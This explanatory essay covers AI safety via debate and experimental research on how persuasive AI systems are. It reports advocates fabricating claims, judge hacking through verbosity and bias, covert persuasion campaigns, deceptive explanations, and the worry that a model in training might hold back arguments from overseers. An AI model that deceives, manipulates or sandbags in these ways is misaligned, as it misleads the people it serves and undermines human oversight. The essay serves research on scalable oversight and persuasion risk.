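# Persuasion and truth in contests between AI advocates

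## What is a contest between AI advocates, and why might truth win it?

In a contest between AI advocates, AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question while a listener decides what to believe. AI safety researchers study such contests because they want a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue in front of a human. Outside the laboratory, people already ask chatbots with different slants about politics and medicine, so rival systems compete to be believed even though no one has organised a contest. In either setting, the listener usually cannot check the answer alone, and may end up closer to the truth or simply follow the better arguer.

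Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, staged contests of this kind about COVID-19. One concerned the true claim that most patients who recover from the virus make antibodies. The layperson judging it first thought it was false, with a confidence of 61 out of 100. Two copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false, and the layperson could question either during the debate. The copy arguing "false" relied on a study in which some recovered patients had undetectable antibody levels. The other replied that 94% of the patients in that study had higher levels than uninfected people, and that the claim was only about most patients. The layperson ended up judging the claim true, with a confidence of 85.

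Each of the two systems here is an AI advocate, a system that someone has assigned or built to argue for one position, whether or not it is true. The layperson is the judge, a role that a group or another AI model can also fill. A debate is a contest in which two advocates argue for opposite answers before one judge.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question only that advocate. Rahman and colleagues gave their consultant the correct answer half the time, to match a debate, where one of the two sides is right. In one session, the claim was that air-conditioning systems carry droplets laden with the virus. The researchers' dataset lists this as true, and the judge initially agreed, with a confidence of 75, but the consultant argued that it was false. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate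 air that can contain the virus. The consultant granted that they can, denied that this meant they spread infection, and returned to the subject of poor ventilation. With no rival to press the point, the judge finished at "false", with a confidence of 100. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats consultancy as a stand-in for the ordinary way of training AI systems on human feedback, where a person rates what one system has produced.

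### Moving people and informing them

An advocate can persuade people without doing them good, though the two are easy to confuse. In a hypothetical experiment, 200 people are split at random into two groups of 100. One group talks to an AI advocate for a false claim, and the control group does not. Afterward, 65 people in the first group agree with the claim, compared with 40 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement, 25 percentage points, which is large. Judge accuracy, the share of people who end with the correct answer, is 35% in the group that heard the advocate and 60% in the control group.

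Had the claim been true, the same 25 points would have lifted accuracy from 40% to 65%. So what matters over many claims is the balance between the two cases. If a share t of the claims that advocates argue for are true, and the persuasive effect is a points for true claims and b points for false ones, then

change in accuracy = t·a − (1 − t)·b.

If half the claims are true, this equals half the difference between a and b. An advocate that is equally persuasive in both directions therefore leaves its audience exactly as accurate as before, however persuasive it is.

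The consultancy sessions came close to that. When the counts that Rahman and colleagues report are pooled, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% among judges who faced a correct consultant and fell from about 61% to 37% among those who faced an incorrect one. Overall accuracy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. These before-and-after figures only approximate a persuasive effect, because there was no control group and the same 68 people supplied all the sessions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. AI assistants moved people's confidence strongly towards whatever they argued for, with no detectable advantage for true claims. Accuracy was 50% beforehand and 47% in the final round on the same questions.

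### The case for debate

Irving and colleagues started from a limit on training by human feedback. A person can rate an AI system's answer only if they can tell a good answer from a bad one, and sometimes the flaw in a bad answer is too subtle to spot unaided. A second system could point out the flaw. But the alleged flaw might not be real, so the first system needs a chance to reply and the second a chance to respond, an exchange that becomes a debate if it continues long enough.

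Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a judge picks the winner. The judge might be told, for example, to favour whichever system said "the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum. Over many games, training pushes each system towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

The argument for expecting honesty from this contest works backwards from what would happen to a lie. If one system gives a false answer, its opponent gains by exposing the error. The liar can defend the answer only with another false statement, which gives the opponent something new to attack, and the dispute narrows until it reaches a point the judge can settle directly. A system that expects to lose this way does better to open with the truth. The argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that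 in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first statement and sure of the opposite after Alice's reply, so the debate stops only when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has admitted that Bali is better than Alaska. Instead of listing every merit of every destination, two strong debaters attack each other's weakest points, and so follow a single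 path through the tree of possible arguments. If an answer survives on that path, that is evidence about the rest of the tree.

For some problems, we can prove that the refuter has the advantage. Suppose Alice reports how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. She then splits that half, and so on. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

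Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the judge with a quick checking procedure H. A single system arguing for "yes" to question q needs a statement x that H accepts. If it has an opponent, H must still accept x after every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra round adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of rounds can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one system's answers can settle problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to get that far. In their only experiment, a toy one, two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak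 image classifier, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

In the original design, each system chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments, including the COVID-19 debates, instead assign the sides, so one advocate must defend a falsehood. This is useful because if the honest side beats every liar, then a system free to choose would learn to be honest. These experiments measure the truth advantage, which is the extra chance of winning that an advocate gets from defending the correct side when both advocates are equally skilled. The central claim is essentially a prediction that this advantage is large.

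### What has to hold

The judge must be able to settle the small question the debate ends on, but does not need to know the answer to the original question. The judge must also accept that one refuted point can defeat an answer, even if its defender made other points that sounded good. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this unnatural. Any evidence the advocates reveal must be genuine, and some questions, such as how a coin landed, cannot be settled without it.

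The advocates need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. In theory, having a system argue against a copy of itself solves this. But equal strength is not enough, because in the prime-counting game Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for large numbers that takes an enormous amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original framework let the honest side compute for a number of steps that grows exponentially. They design debates in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent who can still use exponentially many.

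Each advocate has to gain from the other's defeat, because rewarding both for seeming honest would let them agree on a consistent set of lies. Both also have to argue as well as they can. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), including Irving, worry that a system in training might hold back good counterarguments that it does not want humans to know about. Their requirements also include reliable human judgement and some protection against false arguments so tangled that neither side can find the flaw. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis, though they are hopeful about the research.

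### When the judge cannot check

I would put most of the weight on the judge.

A judge who cannot settle even the last small question has to go by something else, most obviously how fluent an advocate sounds, how much it says, or how well its case fits what the judge already thinks. Irving and colleagues list the last among their reasons to worry. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both systems accept and the judge does not. Carro and colleagues call the general danger judge hacking, where an advocate wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that in debates about detective stories, wordiness, jargon, fallacies and anchoring on early information together shifted human verdicts by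 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side argued for guilt or innocence.

Another COVID-19 debate, about whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, illustrates the problem. The dataset lists this claim as false. The advocate for "false" conceded that men may start out with higher levels but argued that women's levels last longer. The judge, who had begun at "false", switched to "true" and explained that this advocate had tried to shift the focus, so that the other side "wins hands down". The judge based this verdict on how the advocate argued. The verdict may still be fair, given the concession, and perhaps the dataset's label is wrong.

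An AI system can persuade people without lying. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a system that highlights some evidence and ignores other evidence, which leaves an opponent no false statement to refute. A rival could still supply what the first system left out. But the essay leaves open whether people who see two trusted systems contradict each other would work out which one is wrong, give up on the question, or pick a favourite and stay with it.

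### Who has to listen

Everything so far concerns an appointed judge whose task is to hear both sides. Experimenters enforce this quite strictly. Liu and colleagues made participants stay on each speech for a minimum time and mark it as read before they could give a verdict. Zachary Kenton, a Google DeepMind researcher quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, expects debate to beat its alternatives on most tasks because the judge sees both sides and so should be better informed.

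Members of the public don't have to listen to both advocates. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered nearly 300 Americans a choice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, and the right-leaning one by 64.2% of conservatives. Each participant then used only the chosen chatbot for eight headlines. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier experiment in which political identity predicted which AI model people chose even when they were paid for accurate answers, and 71% went back to a model they had preferred before.

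For someone who hears only one side, the contest becomes a consultancy again, with a consultant the listener chose. The main incentive that the case for debate relies on also weakens, because an advocate gains nothing by exposing a rival's error to people who aren't listening. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in each agree with some claim. One group hears only the advocate for the claim, the other hears only the advocate against it, and each advocate shifts agreement by 25 points. Agreement rises to 75% in one group and falls to 25% in the other. Accuracy across the two groups combined is still 50%, whether the claim is true or false, but the distance between the groups' opinions, known as issue polarisation, has grown from zero to 50 points.

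It is uncertain how often real audiences behave like this. He and colleagues built slanted fact-checking bots that were mostly correct, not advocates bound to one answer, and participants had to stay with the bot they chose. In a companion experiment, the same researchers gave every participant both bots in turn, and people did listen to the other side's bot. Their trust in a headline moved about as much when the bot's politics differed from their own as when they matched.

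## How persuasive are AI systems, and does knowing the listener help them?

How far an AI advocate moves people is a separate question from whether they end up right, and is easier to measure. Many studies have compared AI with online crowd workers, who have no particular reason to be good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with stronger opponents. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations.

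### AI against expert humans

In the first three experiments, each listener rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Software randomly matched the listener with a human or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told them which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. A persuasive effect of 10 points means that listeners ended up agreeing 10 points more strongly on average than the control group, not that 10% of them changed sides.

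The human persuaders came from four groups. The weakest were 132 ordinary online workers. The second group came from a three-week knockout tournament that the researchers ran to find naturally talented persuaders, inviting roughly the top tenth of its 1,154 entrants. The third group were professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The fourth group were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

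| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points. The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI models in the same experiment, while the other leads pool several experiments. Training and selection help humans, since the debaters moved people almost twice as far as the ordinary workers did, but even the best human group fell well short of the AI models.

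Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, in case a few were much better than the human average. Even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. The AI models also did better with listeners who initially opposed the position. After talking to an AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups.

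The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, listeners could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that giving away part of a pound may be a poor guide to real donation decisions. That seems right, because a canvasser's skill may lie in getting a stranger to commit to £10 a month, and nobody in this experiment had to make a decision like that.

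The design of the studies is another reason not to read the table as a general ranking of humans and machines. The conversations were all in writing, between strangers, with listeners who had signed up for paid studies. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Both rules made the comparison cleaner but slowed the humans down, and speed mattered a great deal.

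### Why the AI models won

The second experiment tested whether changes to either side could close the gap, starting with the humans. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their past conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

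In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI models wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. The researchers then tested a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly the debaters' length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

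Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI models' lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims an advocate makes in a conversation. Using an automated system to extract and check the claims, they counted about 37 per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the slowed-down one. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

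Listeners' ratings fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was to talk to fell by only about half as much.

The evidence for claim density is good but not conclusive. Slowing the AI down changed its speed, word count and number of claims together, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the claims. In a model that included both, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did. But nobody randomly assigned persuaders to make more or fewer claims at a fixed length.

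The debaters' results also show that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The debaters made 54% more claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at about 1.6 extra, so they went from roughly 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. They then tied with a slowed-down AI that was still making 12. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have won. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or argued each one more effectively.

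It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims. The reason matters in a contest between advocates. If listeners weigh each claim, a rival can undo the damage by refuting the bad ones. If they respond to the number of claims, the rival has to match it, and careful refutation leaves fewer words for doing so.

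### What listeners noticed, and what lasted

After each conversation, listeners said whether they felt their partner had "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared these answers with the share of the partner's claims that the automated checker had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so people who had heard many false claims were hardly more suspicious than people who had heard almost none. The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

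This result is worrying for consultancy, because a judge who can't tell when a lone advocate is fabricating claims has no reason to discount what it says, and the advocate has little to lose by making things up. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy these systems. Debate would instead rely on an opponent to catch errors. These experiments can't show whether that works, because each conversation had only one persuader.

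In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 listeners from the first three experiments rated their views again. Among them, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision after four and a half months. They had not preregistered the September follow-up (published a plan for it in advance), but the drop is far too big to be an accident of the analysis.

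Although about six-sevenths of it had gone, some of the original effect was probably real persuasion, because 1.9 points survived for most of a year. People who only wanted to please the researchers, or who clicked without thinking, would have had no reason to keep a changed opinion that long.

How much this fading protects listeners depends on when they have to decide. If a voter talks to a chatbot in January, most of the effect will have faded by the time they vote in November. But a debate judge gives a verdict as soon as the advocates stop, when the effect is largest, so fading does not protect the judge.

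### Does it help to know the listener?

A human campaigner who knows a voter is a retired nurse will make a different case to her than to a student. AI can make such adjustments for millions of people at almost no cost, so many people expect personalised persuasion to be especially powerful. The most frequently cited evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), for which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 Americans for short online debates.

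The experiment varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4. The opponent either did or did not receive six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topic was one on which Americans hold weak, moderate or strong opinions. Each of the 12 combinations had 50 debates. The study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), lists whether to keep the penny in circulation as a weak-opinion topic and whether colleges should consider race in admissions as a strong-opinion one.

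Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5. The software then told them which side to argue, regardless of what they believed. They exchanged opening arguments, rebuttals and conclusions with their opponent, then rated the proposition again. In the personalised debates, GPT-4 was instructed to use the information "astutely" to find arguments likely to convince that particular person.

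Two figures from this study are widely cited. The odds of higher agreement with the opponent were 81.2% greater when people debated a personalised GPT-4 than when they debated a human who knew nothing about them. The personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time.

Odds are not the same as probabilities. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human end up at 4 or 5 on the agreement scale. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising them by 81.2% gives about 0.78, which corresponds to 44% of people. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, a large effect but nothing like 81% more people persuaded. (The 30% is only an illustration, and the rise would be different from another starting point.)

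The 64.4% is the same result in another form, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If we compare a person who debated the personalised GPT-4 with a person who debated a human, and ignore pairs who were equally persuaded, the first person was more persuaded 64.4% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. This does not mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents.

The comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what the opponent knows, so neither number measures the benefit of personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly cites the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. To measure the effect of the data, we need to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9% over a human opponent, which was not statistically significant. The ratio between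 the two versions is 1.812 ÷ 1.219, so the personal data raised the odds by about 49%.

The original article reported that this difference was significant, with a P value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* published in September, after finding a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease in the odds to a 127.6% increase. The 600 debates were therefore too few to show whether the personal data helped a great deal or not at all. The finding that personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans without that data still stands.

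On average, people in every condition of that comparison except the personalised GPT-4 one moved away from their opponent and towards the side they had been told to argue. Making the case for a position may have helped to convince them of it. The human opponents in this study were therefore a weak benchmark.

Short responses may help explain why the plain GPT-4 did not clearly beat humans, a result that might seem to clash with those of Hackenburg and colleagues. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. If AI persuades by delivering a large volume of information, we would expect this limit to make it less persuasive. The models in the two studies were also about two years apart, so length may not be the whole reason.

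### The evidence against tailoring

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation more directly in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how teachers should handle political topics in school. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view, in one of four ways. Some people read a single generic message, and some read a single message tailored to answers they had given at the start of the survey. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued its case directly or conducted a "motivational interview", a technique borrowed from therapy in which the interviewer asks questions and lets people find their own reasons to change.

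The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all did about equally well, and the interview was often the weakest. Argyle and colleagues had predicted that the interview would do best and the generic message worst. The typical effect was between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. They calculate that they had enough participants to detect differences between the methods of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring, but they would have detected the large one that many people fear.

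Before the correction, the two studies seemed to contradict each other. They now conflict much less, because one found no clear benefit from tailoring and the other found a possible benefit that could not be distinguished from zero. Still, Salvi and colleagues' best estimate is large, and tailoring might have worked better in their experiment for several reasons.

One difference between the two studies is the format. Argyle and colleagues tailored a single message, while GPT-4 in the other study used what it knew about the listener over several rounds of live conversation and could adapt to the replies. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggests that personalisation may help more in conversation for this reason. The evidence so far gives this idea little support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025),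 a far larger study of live conversations, found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted the model.

Another possibility is that tailoring helps when the guess about the listener is right and backfires when it is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Messages written for the recipient's own profile raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Messages written for someone else's profile did worse than generic ones in both. Six demographic facts are a crude guide to what a person cares about, so an AI that relies on them will sometimes misjudge the listener. The gains and losses could then largely cancel out in the average.

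Generic messages may also be hard to improve on. An AI that can list dozens of arguments will probably include the ones that matter to a given listener, even with no information about that person. A persuader limited to two sentences has to choose which arguments to make, and a few facts about the listener might help. This would explain why tailoring looked more promising in the study that kept GPT-4's messages short, although nobody has tested the explanation directly.

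These findings leave open whether richer information about the listener would help more. Argyle and colleagues stress that they tested only one kind of customisation, and that a fact that is harder to obtain might work better. A chatbot that has talked to someone every day for a year would have much more information about them than their age and party. Research on personalisation is thin, and only one of the studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used it at all. For now, the best-supported view is that a few demographic facts add little, and that AI persuades mainly by what it says about the topic.

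### Is this only a laboratory effect?

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political question with a persuader. Ordinary chatbot users mostly want help with tasks such as recipes, code or emails. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for their own purposes.

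Researchers built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered the main experiment. For the next eight weeks, some had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. It was told to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. Everyone else had an unmodified assistant. At the end, some of the people with the unmodified assistant had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those used in laboratory studies.

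The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to roughly 1 percentage point for the stealth campaign (indistinguishable from zero) and 21 points for the open conversation.

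One reason the effect was small is that the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it connects to everyday topics like jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to hear about it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added economic news and conversation suggestions to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned in the eight weeks.

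But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of getting at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Assuming the instructions had no effect on people who never got one, the effect among those who did was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

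The most likely reason is that the mentions were so brief. In a typical stealth conversation that touched on basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. The models were capable of persuading, since in a separate test the same two models moved opinion on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued openly.

Timing also complicates the comparison, because people rated their views right after the open conversation but days or weeks after most of the stealth ones. Among those with an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the stealth effect was about 0.10, though Velez and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. They dropped a second survey planned for four weeks later because the stealth effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have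 lasted. If it had faded as much as the AI effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, only about 0.05 would have remained. This calculation is crude, since the fading there took most of a year, but it suggests that part of the tenfold gap comes from measuring the open conversation's effect sooner.

The campaign was also partly noticeable. People in the stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade them, by a little over 0.1 points on a five-point scale. They were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more users.

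This is one experiment on one issue, and it could overstate or understate how persuasive AI systems are. It could overstate the effect because opinions on basic income should be easier to move than opinions on abortion, and because the researchers paid people to keep chatting. It could understate the effect because the researchers used restrained instructions and didn't train the models to persuade, and because participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A determined company could probably do better than 0.034, but it would have to get around the shortage of openings.

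### Attention and reach

An AI's influence over a whole population depends on how persuasive its message is, how many people hear it, and how long the effect lasts. Suppose an AI moves each listener by 13 points, reaches 5% of the public, and 15% of the effect remains on election day. Average opinion has then shifted by 13 × 0.05 × 0.15, or about a tenth of a point. Doubling the effect on each listener would double that figure, but so would reaching 10% of the public, and reach can vary far more than persuasiveness.

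Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder for AI than being persuasive. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same point in the subtitle of *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't ...". Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is real but hardly revolutionary, because AI makes the conversation cheap but does little to reduce the cost of starting one.

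Few people choose to have the kind of conversation that persuades best. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and under 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. People who do raise politics are likely to be the most engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

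Tadepalli concludes that superhuman persuasion in the laboratory has not carried over to the real world. That may be too strong, because a successful covert campaign would be hard for outsiders to detect, and an effect of a percentage point or less could decide a close election without anyone noticing it in the polls.

Linch describes a field experiment that points the other way. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, and the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. They lied about who they were, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the lying makes the study more realistic as well as unethical, since people who misuse persuasive AI won't follow a research ethics code. He still judges AI to be somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the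 broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention.

The Reddit result fits the argument about attention better than it first seems to, because people post opinions on that forum for others to challenge, so the AI accounts didn't have to compete for their attention. A debate judge has also agreed to listen, as has a voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure. The laboratory figures are probably the better guide to how persuasive AI would be with them.

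## Do AI systems persuade as well for falsehood as for truth?

A listener who agrees to hear out an AI advocate will probably move towards its view. Whether that helps them depends on how often the advocate is right, and on whether being right makes it more persuasive. For an advocate with no opponent, the truth advantage is how much more persuasive it is when arguing for something true than for something false.

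Truth could help a persuader in two ways. People may notice that a claim is false, or that the argument for it doesn't hold together. There may also be more good evidence for true conclusions, which would make them easier to argue for. But an AI model that invents evidence never runs out of it, so any advantage for truth then has to come mainly from listeners noticing false claims or bad arguments.

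### Explanations for the wrong answer

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested short written explanations instead of conversations. They define a deceptive explanation as one that tries to justify calling a true statement false or a false statement true. In one of their examples, a headline claims that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis. An AI assistant might support this by saying that vaccine makers use lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating substances), and that these give off carbon monoxide. Vaccine makers do use both processes, so a reader who looks them up will find some confirmation, but there is no evidence that either one causes significant greenhouse gas emissions.

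In the experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on each, and could then change their rating. Some people saw only a true-or-false label. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". Everyone saw both correct and incorrect verdicts.

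Incorrect labels on news headlines, without explanations, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. The two sets of explanations were similar in length, tone and reading level, so these features can't explain why the deceptive ones had a larger effect.

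Taken at face value, this result means that arguing for the truth is a disadvantage. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty, as false news seems to on social media. The starting ratings may also explain the result. If someone already rates a false headline at 2, an honest explanation can lower the rating by at most 1 point, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to 3. Whenever people start out more right than wrong, an advocate for the wrong answer has more room to move them. The researchers also had not preregistered the comparison between honest and deceptive explanations, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

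The quality of the reasoning made some difference. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and invalid otherwise. An invented example of an invalid explanation is "vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis because vaccine factories use electricity", since a factory can use electricity without being the leading cause of the crisis. Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines, so even an invalid explanation could lead people to doubt a true headline.

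Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This should help somewhat, but a valid argument can start from an invented fact, which people won't detect by checking the logic.

Personal traits offered little protection. Scores on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, made no detectable difference. Labels without explanations misled people more if they trusted AI, but the additional effect of an explanation was no larger for these people. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers did not test knowledge objectively, so this result may reflect overconfidence.

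### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, moved the comparison to live conversations and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

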